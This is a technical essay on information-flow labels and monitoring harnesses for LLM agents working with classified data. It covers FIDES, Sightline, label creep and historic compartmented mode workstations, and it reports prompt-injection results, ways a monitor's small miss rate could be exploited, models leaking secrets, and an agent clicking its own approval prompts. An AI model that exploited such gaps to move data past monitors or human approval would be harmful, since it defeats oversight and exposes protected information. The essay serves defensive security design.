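The harness is a better place for the monitor, because every document enters the window through it and every tool call leaves through it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* puts an interceptor there that checks each tool call independently of the model. In *Parallax* (2026), labels travel with data from one tool call to the next, and fixed rules settle most decisions. A language model advises only on cases that need more judgement. This kind of code can also be short enough for a team to review. The interpreter Garby and colleagues wrote for their language, including its label checks, is about 4,000 lines of Python.

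The harness has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. It can record that the Top Secret intercept was in the context window when the agent wrote the press paragraph, but it cannot determine whether the paragraph depends on the intercept. To be safe, it has to label the whole paragraph Top Secret. If it starts a fresh run for each level instead, the press paragraph can have a lower label, but the agent writing it cannot use the intercept even to decide what to leave out.

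### Long-term memory

Clearing the window is not enough if the agent has saved notes. Suppose the analyst's agent reads the intercept and saves a note that shipments should avoid the port next week. The note is Top Secret because the agent wrote it with the intercept in its window. If the harness later loads the note into a Secret session, the agent is reading up, even though the note does not mention the intercept.

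SEAGENT, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), resets its agents' contexts after each round and uses a separate memory module for continuity. A reset like this lowers an agent's label only if the module keeps a label on every entry and withholds high entries from low sessions. A note made by rewriting or merging old notes must carry the join of their labels.

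A model can still leak a secret that is one line among thousands. In the Social Security experiment, the harness loaded a user profile containing the number into the context window, followed by up to 256,000 tokens of other personal records. With 256,000 tokens of these records, Fairoze and colleagues still extracted the whole number in 6 of 10 trials from Opus and 7 of 10 from Gemini.

### The label of a model trained on classified text

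A language model's parameters, or weights, are also computed from text. If developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on documents $d_1, \dots, d_n$, Denning's rule gives the weights the join of the documents' labels, together with the label of the weights they started from. If the original weights are Unclassified, this is:

$$L(\text{weights}) = L(d_1) \oplus \dots \oplus L(d_n)$$

$$L(\text{output}) = L(\text{weights}) \oplus L(\text{window})$$

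If the training data includes a single Top Secret document, everything the model writes is Top Secret, even when its context window contains only a public web page. If the training documents came from both the Subs and Planes compartments, neither Pat nor Chris could use the model, because each has access to only one compartment. The harness can clear a context window but cannot remove one document from the weights, so the dependable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model from before the training. Garby and colleagues' theorem does not cover secrets the model learned in training, because it assumes the same language model in both runs.

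This label will often be too high, since one document among millions may leave hardly any trace. But it is hard to prove that a particular document left none. Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, cite a lawsuit by the *New York Times* as evidence that the right prompts can make a model reproduce documents from its training data exactly. They worry that a NATO model could reproduce a Secret document for someone with only a Confidential clearance.

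The question is becoming practical. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed a March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* report that the Pentagon was discussing secure data centres where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified systems had read such data but not trained on it. The Pentagon would own the data and first test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The Decoder does not mention what classification the trained weights would have. In September, Vincent described "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, but did not report that anyone had trained them on classified data.

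Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a single model serving the whole Defense Department could give people information above their clearance, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. Fortune (2026) described the same worry among organisations that want to use commercial models on confidential data. Mehta's warning follows from the join. If the weights are Top Secret, a user with a Secret clearance should not get any output from the model without review, even if the question is harmless.

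Özgür and Uygun propose separate weights for separate levels. Their design uses a mixture of experts, a model made of several networks and a router that selects which to use. They would train one expert for each combination of job role and NATO level, and the router would exclude experts above the user's clearance. Four roles and five levels, including unclassified, would require 20 experts. This follows the lattice if each expert is trained only on documents that its users may read and the router is not trained on documents from higher levels either. Özgür and Uygun did not build or test the system. Adding compartments would also make it expensive, because the number of possible labels grows quickly, although few of them may be in use.

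The join can also be too low, because a model trained on millions of unclassified documents might be able to combine them into something that is classified as a whole. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) reports that, for this reason, Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group on generative AI, was studying how language models affect classification guidance.

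For most uses, it is safer to keep classified documents out of the model's weights and have the harness fetch them when they are needed for a request. Özgür and Uygun also describe this option, with a search that returns only documents the user may read. The harness can then label the context window based on what it fetched and discard the window afterwards.

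## Labels that rise as the agent reads

Running a fresh agent for each level keeps labels low, but someone has to know beforehand what each run will read, and an agent usually finds that out as it works. The alternative is the high-water mark rule, which lets the agent read anything its user may read. Whenever the agent reads something with a higher label than its own, its label rises to match, and it never falls.

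Clark Weissman described the rule in 1969, before Bell and LaPadula's first report, as one of the security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system. A user could open any object below their own level, and the system then relabelled the object to match the highest level the user had open. If someone writing a Confidential document checks a spelling in an Unclassified dictionary, the dictionary becomes Confidential. It becomes Secret when a second user checks a word for a Secret report, and Top Secret when a third looks something up for a Top Secret intelligence briefing. From then on, nobody without a Top Secret clearance can check a spelling, even though the dictionary still contains only ordinary words.

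This steady rise is called label creep, and the floating labels of later military workstations were partly meant to limit it. An agent's context window behaves like a Weissman session because its label is the join of the labels of everything the agent has read. The labels of files and memory that several agents share can rise as the dictionary's did. If a spelling tool saves every word that agents look up, one call from a Top Secret session raises the saved list's label for all of them.

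### Ten tool calls in random order

A short calculation shows how fast this happens. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls in random order and one of them returns Top Secret data. That call and all later ones are tainted, meaning that they run under a Top Secret label. If the Top Secret call comes first, all ten are tainted; if it comes second, nine are, and so on. Each position is equally likely, so the expected number is

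$$\frac{10 + 9 + 8 + \dots + 1}{10} = 5.5$$

or 55% of the calls.

With $k$ Top Secret calls, it is easier to count the calls that escape. An ordinary call escapes only if it comes before all $k$ of the Top Secret ones. Among those $k + 1$ calls, each is equally likely to come first, so the chance is $1/(k+1)$. There are $10 - k$ ordinary calls, which gives

$$\text{expected tainted share} = 1 - \frac{1}{10} \cdot \frac{10-k}{k+1}$$

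| Top Secret calls | Ordinary calls that escape, on average | Tainted share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/2 = 4.5 | 55% |
| 2 | 8/3 ≈ 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 6/5 = 1.2 | 88% |

Once its label has risen to Top Secret, the agent can still read more files and write to Top Secret ones, but it can't make calls that send information to readers with a lower clearance, such as the email to the coalition staff.

If the agent made its Top Secret calls last, the tainted shares would be only 10%, 20% and 40%. For example, the analyst's agent could write the press paragraph before it opens the intercept. But an agent often can't predict which call will return the sensitive item, and sometimes it needs that item to choose its next step.

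### How FIDES keeps the planner's label low

FIDES, a design from Microsoft researchers, is meant to avoid this by letting the agent handle data without reading it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) first describes an ordinary agent whose harness tracks labels. The agent's context label is the join of the labels on all the messages so far, which is the high-water mark. FIDES adds several mechanisms to stop that label from rising.

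Every piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and data that combines trusted and untrusted sources is labeled untrusted. The confidentiality label can be secret or public, or a set of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both. The design needs only labels that have a join, so classification levels and compartments would work too.

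The planner is the part of the agent that decides on the next step, with a language model doing the deciding. One cycle goes like this:

1. The planner calls a tool, and the tool returns a result with labels on it, either one pair for the whole result or a pair for each field.
2. The harness compares those labels with the context label. Any field that would not raise the context label goes into the context as usual. The harness stores every other field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
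3. The planner can pass that name to another tool. Just before the call, the harness replaces the name with the stored contents, which keep their own labels.
4. If the planner needs a summary or a detail from a variable, it can put a question to a separate language model. This second model has no tools and sees only the question and the chosen variables. Its answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of the context and the variables it used.
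5. The planner can also open a variable and read it, but then its own label rises.
6. Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against a policy and stops the call if it fails.

The policy has two basic rules. A consequential action must rest on trusted information, and everyone who can read a channel must have permission to read what the agent sends through it. A developer can relax the first rule so that it covers the choice of tool and recipient but not the text of the message.

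Applied to the analyst's task, with classification levels as the confidentiality labels, the calls might look like this:

```
fetch_page("port")                      # -> #page, Unclassified, untrusted
read_report("shipments")                # -> #report, Secret, trusted
read_intercept("latest")                # -> #intercept, Top Secret, trusted

ask_model("Summarise", #report)         # -> #summary, Secret
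send_email(coalition, #summary)         # allowed

ask_model("Describe the port", #page)   # -> #text1, Unclassified, untrusted
send_email(press_office, #text1)        # allowed under the relaxed rule

ask_model("Describe the port, leaving out anything sensitive",
          #page, #intercept)            # -> #text2, Top Secret
send_email(press_office, #text2)        # refused
```

After fetching a Top Secret intercept, the planner can still send a Secret email, which a plain high-water mark would forbid. The planner never reads the web page, so the page cannot change which tools the planner calls or whom it writes to. The page can still change what the press paragraph says. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which instructions in an email make the second model return an empty summary.

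In the last two calls, the agent can carry the intercept around but still cannot use it to decide what to leave out of the press paragraph. FIDES partly works around this by limiting the form of the second model's answer. A yes or no can carry much less information than free text, so the harness records each answer's type along with its labels, and a policy may allow a yes or no where it would block a sentence.

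Limiting each answer to one bit works better against prompt injection than against leaks. A malicious instruction is hard to fit into one bit, but a secret can be a single bit, such as the answer to "Is an attack on the port planned?" Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one port among 1,024.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which covers the data that tools move along any given sequence of calls, but not what an observer learns from which sequence the agent chose. Suppose the planner reads the one-bit answer about the attack and then either sends a finished Unclassified paragraph or doesn't. The paragraph contains no secret, but the press office might learn something if it doesn't arrive. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would in effect forbid any call that may write low data after a call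 that may have read high data. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for office software, but on a classified system it leaves open one of the channels that the 1970s researchers worried about.

### What FIDES achieved in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for most runs. Without policy checks, 152 prompt injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

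Those figures are the researchers' own corrected counts. The benchmark's automatic scoring found three successful attacks on FIDES with the checks on. The researchers rejected such cases because the harness had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had only altered some text. So no attack broke the policy, although an attacker could still have some effect within its limits.

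The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

When both agents had checks, FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent across the four settings. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, the gap was 16 points. On GPT-4o, the unprotected agent still completed more tasks, averaging about 84% against 50% for FIDES with checks.

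Some of this loss comes from the model's trouble with variables. With the checks off, FIDES was 23.7 points behind the ordinary agent on GPT-4o but 6.3 points behind on o1. Both models are old, so current ones would probably lose less. In travel, where the policy lets many tools run on untrusted data, the checks did little to lower the ordinary agent's score, and FIDES lost points mostly because of its added complexity. Moving from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

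Better models will not recover all of the loss, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Costa and colleagues judged that the right sequence of calls depends on the data in about 44% of the banking tasks and 5% of the office tasks. An agent can plan the other tasks without reading the contents of the variables.

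Needless reading was another cause. In one Slack task, the planner requested a list of channels even though the user had already named the ones it needed, and the list lowered the integrity of its context. Costa and colleagues suggest giving planners the labels and the policy so they can look for a plan that avoids violations. Such a planner could also make its most sensitive calls last.

The evidence has a larger gap for classified work. In these tests, the harness created variables only to keep untrusted data out of the context, not to hide confidential data. The results are therefore good evidence that labels can stop prompt injection, but they don't show how much Secret or Top Secret work an agent could finish this way.

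The experimental version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has the same bias. By default, it hides untrusted results from the main model. It does not hide a private file from a trusted source, and that file raises the label of the whole run as soon as the agent reads it. Its known limitations include label creep, which means that once untrusted content enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that content. A developer can set the harness to prompt the user to approve a forbidden call instead of blocking it.

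A classified system would also need a different default for unlabelled data. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the toolkit treats the tool's output as untrusted but public. This helps guard against prompt injection but can expose secrets. A classified system would have to assign every unlabelled result the highest classification level on the machine.

### Removing labels from inputs that did not matter

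Hiding data from the model keeps a label from rising. Other researchers let the model read everything and then try to work out which inputs affected its answer, so that the answer carries only those inputs' labels.

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024, called permissive information-flow analysis. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a subset of the inputs that accounts for the model's response, then has the model write the response again from that subset alone. The second step is valuable because if the model writes the press paragraph again without the intercept in its context, the new paragraph cannot copy anything from the intercept. The intercept could still influence the new paragraph indirectly, because the method chose the subset by looking at a response that the intercept may have shaped.

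*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original response and removes labels from it. It measures attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights over the earlier text, and Sightline records how much weight each head gives to each input while the model writes its answer. A simple statistical classifier, trained on labelled examples, then classifies each input as used or merely read.

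Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. This result can't certify that an input had no influence, because attention gives every input at least a little weight. They construct a case in which a head gives an input about two billionths of its attention, yet changing that input flips the answer. Nothing like this appeared in their data, but the example shows that low attention doesn't prove an input had no influence.

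Sightline bounds only the average error. It scores each input and removes that input's label if the score is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers take many cases in which the model used an input and rank them by score. With 1,000 such cases and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If new cases come from the same distribution, Sightline will wrongly drop the label of a used input at most 1% of the time, on average.

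In a test on prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels at the 1% target, depending on the model. The best competing method on each model removed 22% to 38%. Only 12% to 14% of the labels were unnecessary, however. Multiplying that range by Sightline's removal rates gives an estimated 5% to 9% of all labels removed.

The test closest to the analyst's case used a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as an agent on AgentDojo while the agent was under attack. Xu and colleagues examined 120 steps from 106 episodes. They set a 5% target for the episode miss rate, which is how often a method drops the label of an input that did shape a tool call, averaged over episodes. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep with a miss rate of 3.9%. The next best method removed 38.3%. When a policy blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels,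 none of the 34 attack calls got through.

Sightline is also fast, taking 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per model call, and it can estimate what a closed commercial model used by running the same text through an open one. Its estimates were about as accurate this way, but the researchers tested this only on small open models that they treated as closed.

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for the same kinds of influence in the log of a finished run. It does not lower any labels, so it could serve as a check on a system that does. It searches for copied or paraphrased content, including content that an agent saves in one session and uses in another. If it finds no shared content, it replaces or removes the suspect input and assesses whether the agent would still have made the same call. This resembles the paired runs that could be used to test for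 noninterference, and it can catch an input that changed a decision even when no copied or paraphrased text remains.

On Cai and colleagues' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 187 of 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the 13 misses involved repeated paraphrasing or delayed use of memory, both of which are ordinary for an agent. Their implementation of FIDES found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, but this is weak evidence about label tracking in general. The implementation flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which suggests that it was not recognising the tools there.

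### A miss rate on classified data

A miss rate of 3.9% is a lot for a system that runs all day and handles Top Secret labels. If we took one used input from each of 1,000 episodes, Sightline would lose about 39 of their labels. Not every miss is a leak, because another input may have the same label or the recipient may have a Top Secret clearance. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and people stop taking labels seriously when they are always too high.

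The error rate also varies with the model's confidence in its output. When Xu and colleagues set Sightline to miss 5% of all used inputs on Qwen3-8B, it missed 10.1% in the fifth of cases where the model was most confident. These cases are typically short, definite decisions, such as "do not route ships through this port." Setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence kept the errors within the target at every level, but it removed somewhat fewer labels.

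Attackers pose a harder problem. The bound assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, but someone writing a prompt injection can look for wording that makes the model use a secret in an unusual way. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if any monitor correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, an attacker will use the other 1%. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a probabilistic component. Sightline did well against AgentDojo's injections, but nobody had designed those to fool it.

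Sightline's training examples may also miss some leaks. Three language models created the reference labels by reading the prompt, the input and the output, and judging whether the output visibly reflected the input. They would have trouble spotting the leaks that Fairoze and colleagues found, because a single list of numbers does not visibly reflect the secret number it avoids. If the reference labels count such an input as unused, dropping its label does not count as a miss, and the true miss rate for secrets would be higher than the reported one.

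So the answer depends on who could see the text if its label is lost. On a system high machine, where a lost label exposes a file only to cleared colleagues, a small error rate could be tolerable if accepting it makes the system much more useful. Sightline could also show a human reviewer which sources to compare with a draft. But it is not a sound basis for automatically sending text from a Top Secret session to the press office, because one miss can't be undone and an attacker may be trying to cause it.

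### Dividing the work among several agents

If no method can safely remove labels once they have been added, a designer might still slow their spread by giving sensitive work to separate agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to measure how much this helps. The simulator moves labels around a network of imaginary agents without running a language model, which let the researchers run millions of cases.

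A task in the simulator is a set of tool calls, most commonly 20, with random dependencies between them. Each call belongs to one agent. Some calls return high data, and an agent that receives high data keeps the high label for the rest of the task. When one call needs the output of another agent's call, the data travels by the shortest route through the network. If the data is high, every agent on the route takes the high label too. The simulator calculates the share of calls that return high data or run under a high label, the same measure as in the ten-call calculation.

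Gregory and colleagues compared ten arrangements, including these:

- In a mesh, every agent can talk to every other agent directly.
- In a star, all messages go through a central coordinator.
- In a ring, each agent talks only to its two neighbours.
- In a hierarchy, managers and a supervisor pass messages between the working agents.
- In an ideal network, which changes with each task, the only links are the ones the task needs.

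The mesh did as well as the ideal network, because data never passed through an agent that didn't need it. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the star had about 5 percentage points more tainted calls than the ideal, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3. Across the nine fixed networks, the share of tainted calls fell almost consistently as the density of connections rose (a rank correlation of −0.96). Nine networks is a small sample, but the mechanism is clear enough. A coordinator that forwards one Top Secret result becomes Top Secret, then taints every agent it passes context to.

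This is awkward for designers, since a central coordinator is a natural way to organise agents and a mesh is the hardest network to monitor. Increasing the number of agents from five to 20 reduced the share of tainted calls, because each agent's separate context limits the damage, but it also raised the number of connections the monitor must check in a mesh from 10 to 190. A sparser random network performed nearly as well as the mesh with far fewer connections.

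Grouping the sensitive tools helped in every arrangement, because when one agent makes all the calls to the intercept database, fewer of the others touch Top Secret data. Grouping helped the ideal network most, so the gap between it and the ordinary networks widened.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that design can reduce label creep but not prevent it, since a substantial share of calls were tainted even in the ideal network. The simulation is pessimistic in that its coordinators read everything they forward, whereas a coordinator built like FIDES could forward a variable's name and keep its own label low. The measure also counts every call under a high label as a loss, including calls that a cleared user could make without trouble.

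Neither point solves the problem with the analyst's press paragraph. If the agent writing it has to know which port to leave out, the agent that read the intercept must tell it, and that message carries the intercept's label. The task requires this flow, so rearranging the agents can't remove it. Someone with the authority to downgrade the message has to decide whether to allow it through.

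## Cut and paste between labels on compartmented mode workstations

Intelligence analysts routinely write reports that are classified lower than their sources, and in the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sponsored the compartmented mode workstation for this work. The workstation could show windows at several labels on one screen. An analyst could read a Top Secret intercept in one window, write a Secret report in another, and paste text between them if trusted software allowed it.

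Cummings, Fullan and colleagues explained in *Compartmented Model Workstation* (1987) that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wanted to connect ordinary commercial workstations securely to its intelligence systems. MITRE built a prototype, and Berger, Picciotto and colleagues reported in *Compartmented mode workstation* (1990) that it met the security requirements, was useful in operation and could still run off-the-shelf software. The DIA issued its requirements in 1987 and criteria for evaluating such machines in November 1991. The DIA's *Compartmented Mode Workstation Labeling* lists the criteria among its references.

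Analysts used compartmented mode workstations to read decrypted messages and agents' reports at Top Secret and write Secret reports for political leaders and officers in the field, according to *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. Those Secret reports could not reveal sources or methods because an enemy might capture them. The machines later spread to logistics and drug enforcement. Nextgov's *Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications* (1996) reported that the Army had chosen one for its All-Source Analysis System, and that Digital's version could support up to 2,000 compartments.

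Since everyone who used a machine in compartmented mode had a high clearance, the main risk was in the reports that left it.

### Two labels on every file

Each file and running program on the workstation had two labels. The sensitivity label controlled access under the Bell-LaPadula rules, and changing it required a special privilege. The information label, which did not control access, described the data currently in the file or program and rose as more sensitive data arrived.

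In a position paper in Nazario's *Security Labels for Open Systems* (1990), the proceedings of a government workshop, John Woodward of MITRE, who proposed this scheme, explained why he wanted both labels. With only a fixed label, an analyst has to choose the label of her report before she knows which sources she will need. If she guesses too low, she can't read them all, and if she guesses too high, somebody must downgrade the report before anyone in the field can use it. A patent by IBM engineers, *Integrity mechanism for data transfer in a windowing system* (Carson, Ranganathan and colleagues, 1996), notes that users tended to work at the highest level they could, so even trivial files ended up with high labels.

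Woodward's other main reason was that compartments are a poor way to represent handling instructions such as NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals"). Suppose the Secret logistics report is marked NOFORN and its originator wants to let one coalition officer read it. If NOFORN is a compartment, the administrator can either remove it from the report, which opens the report to every foreign officer with a Secret clearance, or add it to the officer's clearance, which opens all the other NOFORN reports to him. A separate compartment for each exception would work, but there would soon be too many to manage. Some codewords have nothing to do with access. Graubart (1988), in *Dual labels revisited*, also argued for keeping markings out of the sensitivity label. The information label could carry them with the data and leave a person to apply them, much as paragraph markings do in a classified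 paper document.

Williams (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, summarises a formal model of the workstation. Let $S$ be the sensitivity label and $I$ the information label. Data may flow from $a$ to $b$ only if

$$S(b) \geq S(a)$$

and the system then updates the information label of $b$:

$$I(b) \leftarrow I(a) \oplus I(b)$$

The sensitivity label always dominates the classification and compartments in the information label. If someone empties a file, its information label returns to Unclassified.

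Suppose the analyst logs in at Top Secret and drafts her coalition email in one text editor, saving after each step:

| Step | Draft's sensitivity label | Draft's information label |
|---|---|---|
| She creates an empty draft | Top Secret | Unclassified |
| She adds a description from the public web page | Top Secret | Unclassified |
| She adds shipments from the Secret report | Top Secret | Secret |
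| She opens the intercept in the same editor and uses nothing from it | Top Secret | Top Secret |

After the third step, the information label suggests that the draft could be released at Secret. Woodward called this a "downgrading hypothesis" because a person still had to check the text and decide. After the fourth step, the label no longer suggests this, even though the text has not changed.

The second label also helped when a file came from a machine that was not fully trusted. In Woodward's example, a less rigorously tested machine that holds Confidential and Secret data sends a file marked Confidential. The receiving machine can't rely on that marking, so it gives the file a Secret sensitivity label and keeps "Confidential" as the information label. A harness could treat tools the same way, enforcing the highest label that a tool's database might contain and keeping the label the tool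 reports as a hint for a reviewer.

### What became of information labels

According to Anderson, Sun's Solaris was the clear market leader among multilevel systems by 2007, and it dropped information labels. Sun's manual *Planning Labels (Tasks)* (2009) refers administrators to the DIA's document on labels but warns them that the company's Trusted Extensions software does not use information labels.

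Anderson judges the floating labels unsuccessful. They rise too far and too fast if the system tracks every flow correctly, but if it lets them rise more slowly, it misses some of the ways malicious software can move information. He adds that the products built on these ideas were better at separating information than at sharing it.

The second half of this criticism needs qualifying, because the information label was never meant to block anything. Williams points out that a covert channel could make an information label wrong but could not get around the access rules, which used only the fixed label. A wrong information label causes trouble when a person relies on it. A Trojan horse that moved the intercept into a file without raising the file's information label could not send the file to a Secret user, but the analyst might send it herself after seeing the Unclassified label. An information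 label that is nearly always Top Secret is safe but doesn't help her. Harnesses that track a context label must also choose between a label that rises too often and one that misses some flows.

### A paste from Top Secret to Secret

The X Window System, on which many of these workstations ran, normally leaves a paste to the two programs involved. One program has the highlighted text, the other asks for it, and the window system passes messages between them. Neither program is trustworthy enough to move text between classification levels. The design by Carson and colleagues adds a trusted program, the Selection Manager, between them. With all the prompts turned on, a paste from a Top Secret window to a Secret one works like this:

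1. The analyst highlights a sentence in the Top Secret window and pastes it into the Secret one. The Secret program requests the text, and the window system sends the request to the Selection Manager instead of the Top Secret program.
2. The Selection Manager compares the two sensitivity labels. Because the destination is lower, it checks whether the analyst has the privilege to downgrade. If she does not, it refuses the paste, shows her an alert and logs the attempt.
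3. If she has the privilege, a box asks her to confirm the downgrade, and the log records her decision. If the Secret window's own permissions forbid the paste, another box asks whether to override them.
4. The Top Secret program delivers the text to a hidden window. The Selection Manager takes ownership of the text, so the program can no longer change it.
5. The analyst can read the text and set its information label. The Selection Manager rejects any information label above the Secret window's level.
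6. The Selection Manager has a copy of the text itself put in the audit log and waits until the log has it.
7. The Secret program receives the text.

The order of these steps matters. Without the fourth, a dishonest program could show the analyst a harmless sentence and replace it with the intercept after she approved. Carson and colleagues claim that a competing product from SecureWare allowed this, and that it sometimes delivered text before the user had approved it. IBM had an interest in saying so, but the flaw is easy to reproduce in an agent. If a harness asks the analyst to approve an email and the agent can edit it before the harness sends it, the harness may send text she never approved.

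Pasting text from a lower label to a higher one can also leak information. When a Top Secret program requests text from a Secret one, the request carries information downward, such as the requesting window's identifier. The Selection Manager therefore gives the Secret program a dummy identifier.

Sun's version showed the user much the same information. According to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide*, the confirmation box showed why the transfer needed approval, the label and owner of both the source and the destination, and the type and size of the data. It could also display the text on request and include a timer. According to the later *Trusted Extensions Configuration and Administration*, also from Oracle, users need one authorisation to paste to a higher label and another to paste to a lower one. IBM's design let any user paste upward after confirming. The most cautious approach,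 used in a high-assurance window system that Epstein describes in a retrospective, was to allow pasting only from low windows to high ones.

The confirmation box works only if other software can't operate it. *Unix security additions*, a 1991 Usenet discussion, explains that in many window systems a program can simulate the user's mouse and keyboard, so a Trojan horse could perform the cut and paste itself. The remedy is a trusted path, a connection between the user and the trusted software that no other program can imitate. An agent that operates a desktop also simulates mouse and keyboard input, so it can click OK if the confirmation box appears on the desktop it controls.

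### No paste in the context window

A paste involves a source, a destination, an exact piece of text and a person who approves it. When an agent drafts the coalition email from a single context window, no particular sentence crosses from Top Secret to Secret, so the harness has no transfer to block or to show the analyst for approval.

The workstation had this gap too. If the analyst read the intercept and typed what she remembered into the Secret window, she never triggered the Selection Manager. Mediated paste controlled only copying, but much of an analyst's work is rewriting. She combined the sources in her head, and the government relied on her rather than the machine to protect that information. Copying the workstation's controls into a harness would therefore restore only the protection that the machine provided.

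### Harness designs that bring the event back

The variables in FIDES are the closest equivalent to separate windows. When the planner passes a stored text to an email tool without reading it, the harness has everything the Selection Manager had: the text, its label, where it came from and who will receive it. It can hold the text fixed while somebody reviews it. The match is less exact when a second model has summarised the sources, because the harness can list the documents that went into the summary but can't identify which document a given sentence depends on.

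Another approach is to let the model read everything but label each span of text in its context window, such as a message or a paragraph of a report. Input labels alone do not determine how to label the output. Sightline's estimates of which inputs the model used could provide output labels, but these would be much like information labels, which can help a reviewer but are unsafe to enforce as rules.

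A stricter harness could make the agent copy by reference. Instead of writing out the shipment dates, the agent would write something like this:

```
Next week's deliveries to the port:
{{copy #report lines 12-15}}
```

The harness would check the label of the lines the agent chose and insert them itself. Each insertion would be a real paste, with a known source and exact text that a reviewer could compare with the original. This method suits quotations, tables and lists of figures better than paraphrase. It doesn't control the agent's own sentences or its choice of lines. An agent that has read the intercept might copy lines 12 to 14 and leave out the port in line 15, and every insertion would still be correctly labelled Secret. To rule this out, the agent that chooses the lines must not have read the intercept.

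All these designs require the harness to be on every path between sources and outputs, which is hard to maintain as software changes. Toth, a developer working on a multilevel Linux desktop, reported in *trusted X and cut&paste* (2007) that the GNOME terminal used the paste protocol in ways that earlier selection managers could not support. He suspected other programs did too, and thought patching every application was not viable. An agent with a command line creates a similar problem, because one command can copy a report into a draft while the harness receives only the command and not the text. The operating system would have to label both files, or the harness would have to treat everything the command could have accessed as a source of the draft.

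### Prompts that become routine

Once the harness can identify each transfer, it can ask a person to approve it. The workstation designers already expected people to tire of repeated prompts. X sends a large selection in several pieces, and the design by Carson and colleagues could prompt the user for an information label for each piece, so it let the user turn off further prompts after the first. An administrator could also turn off these prompts entirely, and the system then kept the existing label and logged any mismatch.

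Anderson had a similar worry about Windows Vista, which gave files downloaded from the internet a low integrity level and required the user to act before those files could change others. Around the time of Vista's release, he predicted that installing software might require this so often that users would learn to approve viruses as well. The reasoning applies at least as well to an agent, because it can make many tool calls during one task.

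The number of prompts also depends on how accurate the labels are. If label creep has raised the agent to Top Secret and the harness asks for approval whenever a call would write to a lower level, many of the prompts will concern text unrelated to the secret. Someone who has approved many harmless transfers in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, so reducing label creep helps make human approval effective.

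The British product Purple Penelope, a security layer for Windows workstations, relied more on the user's judgement. As Anderson describes it, the system raised the session's label as the user opened more sensitive files, but let the user give the finished work any label. The user had to confirm a downgrade through a trusted path, and an audit trail recorded it. One of the designers told Anderson that they did not expect to stop a determined leaker and mainly wanted to be able to arrest the right person.

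This policy can be reasonable for a human author, since the threat of arrest may deter them. It does not deter a language model, and the audit trail would lead to the analyst who approved the draft, perhaps after reading it carefully. Anderson notes that a clever malicious program could attach classified material to something the user wanted to release. A model can do this without any attacker, as the experiments with hidden words and suppressed numbers showed. In those cases, the approval box would display the whole text and the reader would still find nothing wrong with it.

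Asking for approval once, when a finished text is about to go to readers with a lower clearance, would be more sensible than asking at every tool call. The harness could allow transfers between equal labels without a prompt, as IBM's default did, and show the reviewer the sources next to the draft. It should then send exactly the text the reviewer approved. Even a careful reviewer needs more than a clearance to approve it. On IBM's workstation, an analyst who was cleared to read an intercept could still lack the privilege to paste a sentence from it into a Secret window.

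## Who may approve a release to a lower level

Every multilevel system that people relied on needed an exception to the *-property, the "no write down" rule. Commanders with Top Secret sources have to send orders to troops with lower clearances, which the rule alone would forbid. The exception is the trusted subject, which may write down, such as the Selection Manager on IBM's workstation. The analyst's agent also needs a trusted subject to send its two drafts after reading the intercept. Could a language model be that trusted subject?

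### The burden of proof

The *-property contains the Trojan horse in the analyst's text editor without anyone having to examine the editor. If someone exempts the editor, or any other program, the agency has to show that the program itself is safe.

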